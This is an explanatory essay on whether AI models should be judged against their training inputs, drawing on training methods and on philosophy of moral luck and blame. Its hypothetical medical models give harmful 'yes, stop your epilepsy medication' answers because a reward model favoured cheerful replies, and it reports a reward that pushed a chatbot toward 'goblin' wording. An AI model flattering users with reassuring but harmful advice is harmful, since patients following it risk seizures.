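# Judging AI systems by their outputs relative to their training data

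## How training shapes a model, and what it means to judge the model against its training

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, sets up a process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its output fits a large body of examples and scores well on some form of feedback. Nobody writes the model's answers in advance or the rules by which it composes them. The model's later behaviour, good or bad, results from this process and what the user types.

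People also get much of their character from things they did not choose, such as their parents, their schooling and the decade they grew up in. Some ethical views allow for this when assigning blame or praise, while others hold everyone to one standard. Judging an AI system relative to its training is an attempt to make the same allowance for a machine, by asking whether an output was better or worse than the training would lead us to expect. This sounds fair to the model but less fair to a user who is hurt by following its bad advice. What caused an output, who is responsible for it, and how dangerous or valuable it is are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, but answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

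### The stages of training

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, which predicts each next token, a short chunk of text often only a few characters long. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network assigns to the tokens that actually came next. *Notice On Model Training* (2024), a plain-language account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likens the resulting model to a sophisticated autocomplete.

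The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that in some context a share *p* of the examples continue one way and the rest another, and that the model gives the first continuation probability *q*. Its average penalty is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards reproducing the frequencies in its data, including how often mistakes appear.

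The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a pretrained network, or base model, is generally not yet suited to practical use. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, since many web pages do that. So the developer fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. The model still learns by prediction, but from examples that somebody picked to show how an assistant should behave.

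In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and the developer's system scores them. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets out the most familiar version. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. There is usually a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from that model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For mathematics and code, developers can instead use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones, a method that *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as largely confined to such formal settings. Companies usually revise the preference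 data, the policies and the reward models, and train again.

The training stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate phase, and 45 billion for everything afterwards. Under 1% of the text goes into turning the base model into an assistant, but that small share has a large effect. In the early InstructGPT experiments, people preferred models tuned with human feedback to much larger base models guided only by a prompt.

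### Training inputs, and who chooses them

A model's training data are the examples it learns from, such as text, images, code and conversations. Its training inputs are everything that shapes it during training: the data, the objective, and the feedback or rewards. Discussions of what a model "got from its data" should make this distinction, but often don't.

In November 2025, users of ChatGPT complained that the latest model had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a personality setting named "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". A fashion on the internet would have spread the word more evenly. The setting's instructions, which asked for playful language, explained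 part of the concentration. But OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The habit then spread to conversations without the setting, and some of the model's answers containing these words went into the fine-tuning data for later models. The words were in that data because of earlier training, so a search of only the original web text would have missed the source of the habit.

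Olmo 3 is another useful example because its developers published the data and code for every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, first released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. They then continued the same run to 2,300 steps, making more passes over the same dataset without adding new examples. The model's score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

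The developer makes most of the decisions about what a model is trained on. The people who wrote the web pages mostly had no model in mind and decided little beyond whether to publish. A site's operator can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt, and Anthropic and the Olmo team both write that their crawlers comply. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents and threw out 84.6% with filters for spam, adult content, repetition and languages other than English. Removing duplicates brought the collection down to 9.7 billion. They sorted what remained by topic and by quality, using a quality classifier trained on examples they had picked. They also included some sources several times, so 137 billion tokens of program code became 409 billion in the final mix. To help set the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and searched for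 the blend with the best predicted test results, which favoured science and software. The finished models improved in those areas and slipped slightly on general knowledge, which the team attributes to its own emphasis.

Anthropic discloses less about its data, but it lists more contributors. In the June 2026 system card (a report published with a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and adds that crowd workers choose between responses and probe for unsafe ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the training summary in the November card for the 5.2 models is not meaningfully different. Crowd workers therefore help shape how the model responds, though the company sets their instructions and the purpose of their work. Other models shape it too, and when a model judges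 responses in place of people, its biases may pass into the feedback. Users can also contribute. The Olmo fine-tuning data include more than 76,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

The developer also decides the purpose of training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character that the company wants its model to have. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive. It also concedes that its methods are imprecise and may instil flawed values by accident. A developer can choose an input without foreseeing its effect, as when OpenAI rewarded playfulness and got goblins in its model's outputs. The model chose none of the inputs, even when they included its own earlier outputs.

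### Blame, credit and audit

Blaming an agent means holding it at fault for something bad, and it goes with responses such as resentment, reproach or a demand for an apology. Giving an agent credit means treating something good as its own achievement, so a student who copies the right answer earns no credit for it. Auditing a system means examining it against some standard to find out what it does, why it does it and what needs repair. An audit can be done without settling whether the system is a moral agent, as when engineers audit a bridge.

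The word "responsible" covers several relations, and in these cases one can hold without the others. To be causally responsible for something is to have helped bring it about, as a storm is for a fallen tree. Moral responsibility makes blame or praise appropriate. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection that includes some control over the outcome, the ability to know and consider the consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. The Control Principle is the idea that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that they control it. Legal responsibility depends on what the law attaches to an act or a role, and a manufacturer can be legally responsible despite having taken every reasonable care.

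Someone can be answerable for a harm without deserving blame for it. They are answerable if others may rightly ask them to explain the harm and respond to it. A developer that could not have foreseen a dangerous answer from its model may still owe its users an account of what happened and a correction.

### Two models with the same failure

Suppose people with epilepsy who feel fine ask two language models whether they can stop their medication at once. The harmful answer is yes, because sudden withdrawal can bring on seizures. Both models give that answer in 2% of such conversations, but it appears in 10% of the relevant examples in Model A's training data and only 0.1% of those in Model B's.

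| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers among relevant training examples | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harmful answers in relevant conversations | 2% | 2% |
| Rate in conversations divided by rate in data | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmful answers per million relevant conversations | 20,000 | 20,000 |

An absolute assessment judges an output by a fixed standard, whatever the model was trained on. If the standard allows the harmful answer in at most 1% of these conversations, both models fail by the same margin. A relative assessment compares the output with a baseline, which is the behaviour one would expect from the training inputs. If the baseline is the rate in the data, Model A gives the harmful answer at a fifth of the expected rate and Model B at twenty times that rate, so Model A looks better than its training data would suggest and Model B looks worse.

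The rate in the data is a natural baseline for a model fresh from pretraining. As the formula above implies, a base model that had learned its examples perfectly would give the harmful answer 10% of the time in one case and 0.1% in the other, provided that users' questions resemble the contexts in the data. Later training stages can change both rates. Under the reinforcement objective described earlier, the best achievable model multiplies the starting odds of an answer by *e* raised to the power of its reward advantage divided by β. Going from 0.1% to 2% requires the odds to rise about twentyfold, which takes a reward advantage of roughly 3β. If the people who compared answers for Model B's developer liked short, reassuring replies, and the reward model learned to score a cheerful "yes" that much above a cautious "no", then 2% is the rate to expect from the data and the reward together,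 even though it is twenty times the rate in the data.

A baseline that included every input to training, even the random numbers used at the start, would predict each model's behaviour completely and leave nothing to compare. A relative assessment must therefore leave something out of its baseline, and the assessor should explain why. Formal measures can show how far a model departs from its data, but they cannot justify what the baseline leaves out.

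The ratios also don't show how careful either developer was. Developer A may have reached its low ratio of 0.2 by scraping a forum without looking at it and then paying neurologists to correct the model, or by rewarding a cautious tone that happened to lower the ratio. Developer B may have assembled its medical texts with great care and still ended up with a ratio of 20 because it then trained the model with a badly chosen reward that it never tested.

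The difference in how the two models were trained doesn't matter to the person with epilepsy, who has a 2% chance of getting bad advice from either one. An engineer who has to repair the models will want to know about it, because the obvious place to start is the data for Model A and whatever happened after pretraining for Model B. An auditor may also want to know, out of worry that unusual prompts could bring back more of what Model A's later training suppressed. It is harder to say whether the difference should affect blame or credit, and the answer may not be the same for a model as for the company that built it.

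## Moral luck and the principle that we are judged only for what we control

The idea of making allowances for a model's training gets most of its appeal from the Control Principle, which limits moral assessment to what people control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) draws the corollary that two people do not deserve different moral assessments if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

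The principle that we are judged only for what we control seems right in easy cases. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that someone pushed her, you stop blaming her. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of only one of them, the driver who kills the dog is no worse a person than the other.

In other cases we seem to ignore both. Suppose two gunmen shoot at their victims with the same intentions, but one victim trips and the bullet misses. We blame the successful gunman more, and American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although neither gunman controlled whether his victim tripped. If the harsher judgement is correct, this is a case of moral luck, in which we rightly judge someone for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. People who deny that moral luck exists accept that we make such judgements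 but think they are mistaken.

### Four kinds of luck

The modern debate began with a 1976 paper by the philosopher Bernard Williams and a reply by Thomas Nagel. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the later version of his reply, Nagel distinguishes four ways in which luck affects what we judge people for.

Resultant luck is luck in how one's actions turn out. Nagel imagines a driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will have only slight negligence to regret, though he was just as negligent. Nagel observes that culpability in such cases seems to equal the agent's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. He doesn't think these judgements are passing feelings, because we can make them before we know the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath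 knows, while rushing back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't.

In Williams's best-known example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. In the essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, Williams points out that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would wonder about a driver who got over it too easily. Williams calls the driver's feeling agent-regret, which is regret about one's own action, and people often express it by trying to make amends. If the driver's unease would go away once he learned that an insurer had paid the family, Williams thinks he is regarding the death from the outside, as a loss that somebody had to bear. Agent-regret does not imply blame,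 and Nagel agrees that a faultless driver has nothing to reproach himself for.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who led a quiet life in Argentina, might have become a camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. We condemn only the first, because we judge people for what they do and not just for what they would have done.

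Constitutive luck is luck in one's traits and dispositions. An envious person largely can't help being envious, but we think less of him for it even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and never harms them. Kant thought this made no sense, since condemning a quality implies that the person ought not to have it. Nagel finds Kant's reasoning persuasive, but admits that the judgements return "as soon as the argument is over". Whether a deprived childhood excuses an adult's crimes is also a question about constitutive luck.

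Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. Nagel treats it as the problem of free will. Some philosophers regard this category as redundant because a person's character and circumstances already include everything that leads up to an act.

### How responsibility shrinks to a point

Nagel's main argument applies the Control Principle to each kind of luck in turn:

1. We can blame or praise people only for what is under their control.
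2. The results of an action depend partly on events outside the agent's control, so we should disregard the results and judge the choice.
3. The choices people face depend on circumstances that they did not control, so we should disregard those as well and judge how the person would choose in various circumstances.
4. How a person would choose depends on temperament and character, which are largely outside the will's control. If we disregard them, only a bare act of will remains.
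5. The act of will itself results from earlier events that the person did not control.

Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency then seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", leaving nothing to judge. What someone did becomes part of a longer sequence of events, which we can deplore or celebrate but not blame or praise.

Nagel is unwilling to reject the first premise, the Control Principle, because our confidence in blaming someone weakens whenever we notice a new way in which they lacked control. He therefore doesn't see the principle as a generalisation that a few counterexamples could refute. He compares the problem to scepticism about knowledge, which also seems to arise when we apply our ordinary standards consistently.

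The steps after the first premise are easier to question. Each concludes that because something depends partly on luck, we should leave it out of our judgment altogether. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, points out that people can lack control over their circumstances and still control what they do in them. A murderer who did not arrange his clear line of fire still decided to shoot. The argument needs the stronger premise that controlling an act requires control over everything the act depends on, which no human being has ever had.

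Many philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism reject the stronger premise. On one common version of their view, people have enough control if they can recognise good reasons and act on them, however they came to have that ability. Nagel's only objection to this kind of reply is that it doesn't explain why we find the sceptical argument compelling. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the sceptical argument is sound.

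### Whether people really judge by outcomes

Another response is to keep the Control Principle and explain away the judgements that seem to conflict with it. According to the epistemic argument, we blame the successful murderer more because we rarely know how committed anyone was to a plan, and success is some evidence of commitment. If we were certain that both gunmen had the same intentions, we would stop distinguishing between them. Norvin Richards extends the argument to circumstances, since what people do is often our best evidence of what they would do elsewhere, but it is hard to see how to extend the argument to character.

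Psychologists can test part of this by asking people to judge one case or to compare two. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses two stories much like Nagel's example of the bath. Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and comes back to find him drowned. Beth does the same but finds her son where she left him. In the first experiment, each of 196 people in the United States read one story and rated the mother on seven-point scales. Anna's ratings were higher than Beth's by 0.39 standard deviations for blame and 0.79 for deserved punishment.

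The results changed when people could compare the mothers. Of 95 people who read both stories, 87% gave Anna and Beth identical ratings for blame, but only 64% gave them identical ratings for punishment. Kneer and Machery then tried a story about a toymaker who doesn't test the paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. They gave 320 people two versions, one in which three children die and one in which the paint is harmless. Of these people, 83% blamed the toymakers equally and 55% would punish them equally.

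To find out why people who see a single case judge differently, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about the mother's state of mind and the danger to the child. Readers of Anna's story put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for Beth's. They also agreed more strongly that she should have expected one, which is how the experiment measured negligence. They did not think she knew or believed anything Beth didn't. In the toymaker's case, once the analysis controlled for perceived probability and negligence, the outcome had no significant effect on blame, but it still had a direct effect on punishment.

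People therefore seem to infer from a death that the risk was high, and from the high risk that somebody was careless. This supports a version of the epistemic argument in which people infer negligence rather than a hidden intention. Kneer and Machery consider the inference a mistake, a form of hindsight bias, because negligence depends on how likely the harm was before it happened. They acknowledge a more charitable interpretation, that an accident is evidence that accidents were likely. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, found the same pattern in ten further experiments with 2,043 participants and argue that it is a systematic distortion. *They should have known better* reports two experiments about a driver, with 343 and 341 participants, in which the outcome again had only a slight effect on blame, mostly through judgments of negligence,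 and a substantial effect on punishment.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of resultant luck hardly arises, because most people who compare the two cases do not blame the unlucky person more. This is good evidence against philosophers who take the opposite intuition for granted. It is weaker evidence about who deserves what, since most people could be wrong and nearly all the participants were Westerners. The experiments also test only resultant luck, so someone who blames Anna and Beth equally may still blame a cruel person for a cruelty he never chose to have.

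### Blame for what one would have done

Michael Zimmerman follows the Control Principle further than almost anyone. He distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility (what they are responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy or praiseworthy they are). A murderer is responsible for a death and someone who tries and fails is not, so the scope differs, but the two can be equally blameworthy. Zimmerman thinks only the degree has to be free of luck.

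Zimmerman then applies this to other kinds of luck. George shoots and kills Henry. Georg doesn't shoot Henrik, but only because a truck blocks his view, or because he is too timid, or because he is deaf and never hears the insults that would have enraged him. Zimmerman holds that if Georg would have freely killed Henrik but for some such factor beyond his control, he is as blameworthy as George. Georg may not be responsible for anything, yet he is responsible to the same degree as George. It follows that we all deserve blame and praise for countless things we never had the opportunity to do.

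Hanna replies with the case of Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, isolated utopia. Jenny has therefore never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny, and she would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Zimmerman's view implies that she is already as culpable as an actual collaborator. Hanna finds this implausible because those conditions are so remote from Jenny's life that she has had no strong reason to prepare for them.

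Another of Hanna's characters, Jimmy, has promised his wife to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes care to drive past only when it is closed, if at all. On Zimmerman's approach, he seems as culpable as a man who broke the promise. One could limit the approach to people who cannot control whether they face the temptation, but then Jimmy's guilt would depend on the restaurant's opening hours. He would become culpable when it closed, because from then on he could not drive past it while it was open.

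If people choose freely, there may also be no fact about whether Georg would have fired. Zimmerman suggests using probabilities instead. If there was a 99% chance that Georg would have fired, then either he is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna objects with a case in which the truck moves and Georg gets a clear shot but decides not to take it. It may still be true that he was 99% likely to fire, but he is surely not 99% as culpable as a murderer.

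Hanna keeps the Control Principle, at least for the sake of argument, and drops the corollary. George and Georg can each be judged for something they controlled, but for George that was a murder and for Georg only a plan, and a murder is worse. Most support for the corollary comes from a feeling that judging George more harshly would be unfair to him. Hanna answers that culpability is not something that anyone distributes. If you come across a drowning child and I never do, you have a chance to be a hero that I lack, but nobody has treated me unfairly.

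### Accepting moral luck

Philosophers who accept moral luck outright have to say what should replace the Control Principle. Michael Otsuka proposes that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. On this view, the careful driver who kills a dog is blameless, but a reckless driver who kills one may deserve more blame than a reckless driver who hits nothing, because each could have avoided blame by driving properly. A defender of the Control Principle can reply, following Zimmerman, that the reckless driver who killed the dog is responsible for more things but is not more blameworthy.

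Robert Hartman argues that it is arbitrary to accept luck in circumstances and reject it in results. He describes three would-be murderers with identical plans. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one kills her target. If the sneezer is less blameworthy than the one who hit the bird, then by analogy the one who hit the bird is less blameworthy than the killer. The argument only works if we agree that the sneezer is less blameworthy, and many people would say that a sneeze makes no difference. Michael Moore appeals to our feelings. We resent people more when they cause harm and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, and he thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Kneer and Machery's results count against him to some extent, because most people who compare two such cases blame both agents equally, but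 the average blame rating was still somewhat higher for the agent who caused harm.

### Applying the four kinds of luck to AI

These philosophers were writing about people, so applying their categories to AI systems is an analogy. It works best for developers, because the people who run a company make choices.

Resultant luck affects developers whenever a failure is rare. Suppose two developers test their models equally carefully, and each model still has a one-in-a-million chance in any conversation of giving an answer that kills someone. After a million independent conversations each, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of the two models has given such an answer. Under the corollary, the two developers deserve the same blame, which is none if their testing was as good as anyone could ask. If both skipped an obvious test, Otsuka could blame the unlucky developer more, while Zimmerman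 would say that the unlucky developer is responsible for more but is no more blameworthy.

Luck matters much less when failures are common. If two models each have a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer in any conversation, then over a million conversations each will usually end up within 300 of the expected 20,000 harmful answers. A developer can't plausibly attribute such a total to chance, although chance still affects how many users follow the harmful advice.

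The experiments suggest caution in judging a developer after an accident. The public usually hears about the model that did harm but not about its equally risky competitors, much like people who read only Anna's story. David Enoch compares such judgements to assessing a basketball coach who has to pick a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the chances she knew about, regardless of whether the ball went in. Similarly, we can judge a developer by what its tests showed before release and which other tests it could reasonably have run.

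A developer that is not at fault is still in a position like the lorry driver's. A company may not be able to feel agent-regret, but Williams's question about insurance still applies in practice. Even if compensation covered the victim's costs, the developer would be answerable, though not blameworthy, and would owe an explanation and a repair that a competitor or bystander would not.

A model's circumstantial luck depends largely on what users ask it. A model that nobody consults about epilepsy medicine may have the same harmful disposition as one that has already misled hundreds of patients. Zimmerman's question about what the agent would have done is easier to answer for a model than for a person. Nobody can send the emigrant back to Germany in 1930, but an engineer can ask a copy of the model an untried question thousands of times and count the harmful answers. That count measures how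 dangerous the model is, but whether it could also measure guilt depends on the arguments about Georg and Jenny.

A model's dispositions resemble an extreme form of constitutive luck. Nagel allows that a person's envy may come partly from earlier choices and may yield to effort, whereas a model chose none of its training inputs. Models A and B, the two medical models, gave the same harmful answer equally often after learning from very different data. Everything that distinguishes them comes from training, which neither controlled, so under the corollary neither can deserve more blame than the other. A relative assessment may correctly show that Model A did better than its data would suggest. The Control Principle made relative assessment look fair, but it gives us no reason to treat that result as moral merit, because Model A did not control whatever made it better.

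Zimmerman's test doesn't help with this kind of luck. We can imagine Georg without his timidity and still be thinking about Georg. But if all of a model's dispositions came from training, imagining it without that training leaves no character to judge. One option is to count the trained parameters as essential to the model. A network with different training is then a different model, so we can't ask what this one would have done with different training, and our judgement of it still depends on luck. Zimmerman concedes that luck in people's essential traits may also be impossible to eliminate. The other option is to count only the network's design as essential. The same model could then have been trained to give almost any answer, kind or cruel, so by Zimmerman's test every model with that design is equally blameworthy and equally praiseworthy.

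It is also possible to hold the earlier steps of a model's training fixed and vary the rest. The Olmo team, for example, made its model safer by continuing the same training run, so it is natural to say that the earlier version would have been safer with more training. Someone has to decide which steps to hold fixed, just as someone has to decide what a baseline leaves out.

Causal luck applies to everyone involved. A model's output follows from its parameters, the prompt and any random numbers used to pick tokens. If determinism is true, the decisions of the engineers who trained it also follow from earlier causes, including an education and temperament they did not choose. Nagel's argument therefore cannot excuse the model without also excusing the developer. Anyone who blames the developer accepts that people can control a choice without controlling everything that led to it, and needs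 to explain what control the engineers had that the model lacked. The engineers could, for example, have examined the data before using it, tested the model before releasing it, or decided not to release it.

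## How upbringing and circumstances bear on blaming a person

People make allowances for a bad upbringing without first deciding whether anyone controls their own character. A bad upbringing can affect blame in several ways that are easy to confuse. It may have left someone unable to see what was wrong with an action, or unable to hold back from it, which works like an ordinary excuse. It may also make the rest of us doubt that we would have turned out any better, or mean that somebody wronged the wrongdoer first, but neither of these excuses the person in the same way.

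### Robert Harris

In 1978 Robert Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego, planning to use it in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys dead. Afterwards he ate a hamburger they had bought and laughed at the idea of posing as a police officer to break the news to their parents. California executed him in 1992.

In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), the philosopher Gary Watson describes Harris's killings and then his childhood. Harris's mother pushed him away or hit him when he wanted affection. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, and other inmates raped him there. His sister remembered him as a gentle child who came out of prison cruel. Readers who are simply horrified by Harris at first usually have more complicated feelings about him by the end.

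Watson is testing P. F. Strawson's theory that holding people responsible is largely a matter of being ready to feel resentment, indignation or gratitude towards them. Strawson thought we suspend these attitudes towards some people, such as small children and people who had been "unfortunate in formative circumstances". Watson asks why a bad childhood should be a reason to suspend them. He suggests that resentment is a way of making a moral demand on someone, which is pointless if they can't understand it. Harris had rejected moral demands so completely that he might seem exempt from blame. But then anyone could be exempt by being evil enough. Michael McKenna (1998), in *The Limits of Evil and the Role of Moral Address*, denies that Strawson's theory has this result. The natural solution is to distinguish people who can't understand a moral demand from people who understand it but don't care,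 and Harris seems to have understood.

So Harris's childhood is not good evidence that he lacked a capacity, but it does make his cruelty intelligible as a response to cruelty. Our sympathy for him as a child then competes with our outrage at him, and Watson thinks neither cancels the other. The story also suggests that a reader who had lived Harris's life might have become as vicious. Most people with terrible childhoods never murder anyone, so perhaps the reader wouldn't have either. But if a calmer temperament would have made the difference, it is hard to take credit for that, because temperament is again a matter of constitutive luck. Recognizing this luck makes us less sure of our right to look down on Harris, but it doesn't settle whether he could have let the boys go.

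Harris had his own complaint against his parents and the officials who put him in that prison at fourteen, but he had none against the two boys.

### JoJo, the dictator's son

Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, invents a case in which the upbringing does remove a capacity. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He grows up watching his father work and comes to admire him. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, and nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he enthusiastically answers yes.

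Some philosophers think people are responsible for actions that come from values they endorse on reflection. JoJo meets that condition, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible. She doubts that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently, but that alone can't excuse him, because nobody creates the self they act from, and requiring people to do so would excuse everyone. Wolf instead requires sanity, which she defines as the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong. Sane people with ugly values can recognize what is wrong with those values and change, but JoJo's upbringing both gave him his values and ruined his ability to assess them.

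On this account, JoJo's history matters only because it left him unable to see that torture is wrong. Someone who lost that ability through a brain injury at thirty would have the same excuse, and a prince who had exactly JoJo's childhood but kept the ability would have none. Other philosophers think history matters in itself, and often cite Alfred Mele's story of a brainwashed professor.

Wolf relies on the reader's sense that JoJo is not responsible. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, David Faraci and Shoemaker collected data on what people think about the case, and the data do not seem to support her. A survey can't settle what JoJo deserves, but this one does mean that Wolf needs to do more than appeal to what everyone believes.

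### Not knowing that it is wrong

Few people grow up like JoJo, but many more grow up among people who share some false moral belief, and never have much reason to question it.

Gideon Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) begins with Ed, who walks across private land without knowing it. If Ed carelessly missed clear signs, he is to blame for his ignorance and therefore for trespassing. If he looked out for signs and somehow missed them, he is to blame for neither, even though he could have checked the municipal office's records beforehand. Rosen thinks the same holds for ignorance of right and wrong. An ancient Sumerian lord bought and sold slaves in a society where people agreed that it was bad to be a slave but never questioned whether it was wrong to own one. Seeing that it was wrong would have taken a moral genius. An American father in 1952 saves for his sons' college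 education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks that way. Rosen holds that both men acted wrongly but neither is to blame.

The argument excuses a great many people. On Rosen's view, people are to blame for their ignorance only if it comes from an earlier failure, such as not asking a question they ought to have asked. But people often fail to ask because they don't realise they should, and blaming them for that requires a still earlier failure. We can blame them only if we eventually reach a point where they did something they knew they should not do. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, and it may be rare.

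Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, replies that not knowing something is different from being wrong about it. If Alice spoons cyanide into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be cyanide or sugar, she is plainly to blame for poisoning him, even though she doesn't know it is cyanide. Similarly, someone who suspects that an action is wrong and does it anyway can't plead ignorance. A doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies doesn't falsely believe that checking is optional, so Rosen's argument doesn't excuse her either. At most, it excuses people who are convinced that they are doing nothing wrong.

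A person may be to blame even for that conviction. Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that people who profit from a practice have a motive for not examining it. She calls the result affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one could and should know. Her argument weakens the example of the Sumerian lord, who gained a good deal from slavery and could have asked his slaves what they thought of it.

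Some people think carefully about morality, without deceiving themselves, and still get it wrong. One of Harman's examples is a man who grew up in a Mafia family. He believes that he owes deep loyalty to the family business and nothing to outsiders, and he kills a store owner who won't pay for protection. Harman thinks the man is to blame because he knows he is killing someone for refusing to pay, whether or not he believes that this is permissible. By contrast, a woman who gives someone cyanide, honestly believing it is sugar, has nothing in her mind that counts against her. Harman accepts that the man is unlucky, but thinks his bad luck is that he has become, in some respects, a bad person.

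Rosen and Harman each rely on an example that favors their own view. We are reluctant to blame Rosen's Sumerian lord but ready to blame Harman's Mafia killer. The two also disagree about what we blame people for. If we blame people for failing to do what we could reasonably expect of them, Rosen's excuse is strong. Harman suggests, following Nomy Arpaly, that we might instead blame people for caring too little about what matters morally. On that view, a bad upbringing can explain why someone cares too little without excusing it.

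### What a bad history changes in court, and what it leaves alone

American courts let juries consider a murderer's background when deciding whether to sentence him to death. In 1989 a Maryland judge convicted Kevin Wiggins of murder. At sentencing, his lawyer told the jury that it would hear about his difficult life, but introduced no evidence of it. Wiggins's mother had neglected and beaten him, and he had been sexually abused in foster care and spent time homeless. In *Wiggins v. Smith* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that his lawyers had failed him by not investigating this history, which it considered relevant to his moral culpability.

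Wiggins was still guilty of murder after the decision. Jurors weigh mitigating evidence after a conviction, when they are deciding how much punishment a murderer deserves. They don't have to agree on why his history matters. One may think abuse damaged his self-control, while another feels that a state which put him in abusive foster homes should hesitate to kill him.

The same evidence can also count against a defendant. Texas used to ask capital juries whether the defendant had killed deliberately and whether he was likely to be violent again. A juror who learned that his father had beaten him might blame him less but also think him more likely to be violent again. In *Brewer v. Quarterman* (2007), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court called such evidence a "two-edged sword" and held that the Texas questions did not let jurors give it proper weight as a reason for mercy.

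A bad history doesn't make an act less wrong. Rosen insists on this, since without a wrong there would be nothing to excuse. The father in 1952 treated his daughters unfairly whether or not he could have known better.

It is less clear what the victim can still claim. Rosen thinks that once the father sees what he did, he should apologise, make amends if he can, and feel something like the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver. He also thinks the daughters would be morally obliged to forgive him, which is a lot to ask. The legal philosopher John Gardner points out that an excuse can sometimes free a wrongdoer from a duty to apologise or make reparation, as well as from punishment. But if Harris had only wounded one of the boys, the boy would have needed the same surgery whatever Harris's childhood had been like, and he would have had a claim to somebody's help even if Harris owed him nothing.

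### Measuring effort by rank

Jurors can agree that circumstances matter without knowing how much. The economist John Roemer proposed a way to measure this, although he designed it for distributing public resources rather than assigning blame.

In a mid-1990s Boston Review essay, Roemer asks how much of a smoker's treatment for lung cancer the public should pay for. How long people smoke is partly their own choice and partly a result of circumstances such as their class and whether their parents smoked. He proposes that society list the circumstances it considers beyond people's control and group people who share them into types. Suppose the median sixty-year-old white female college professor who smokes has done so for 8 years, and the median sixty-year-old black male steelworker for 30. Roemer treats these two as equally responsible, so if the public pays all of her medical costs, it should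 pay all of his. A professor and a steelworker at the 80th centile of years smoked within their types should also get equal support, though less than the people at the median.

Roemer reasons that people don't choose their type, so they can't be responsible for how much people of that type usually smoke. If every steelworker had smoked for thirty years, he would say that a steelworker effectively had no opportunity to do anything else.

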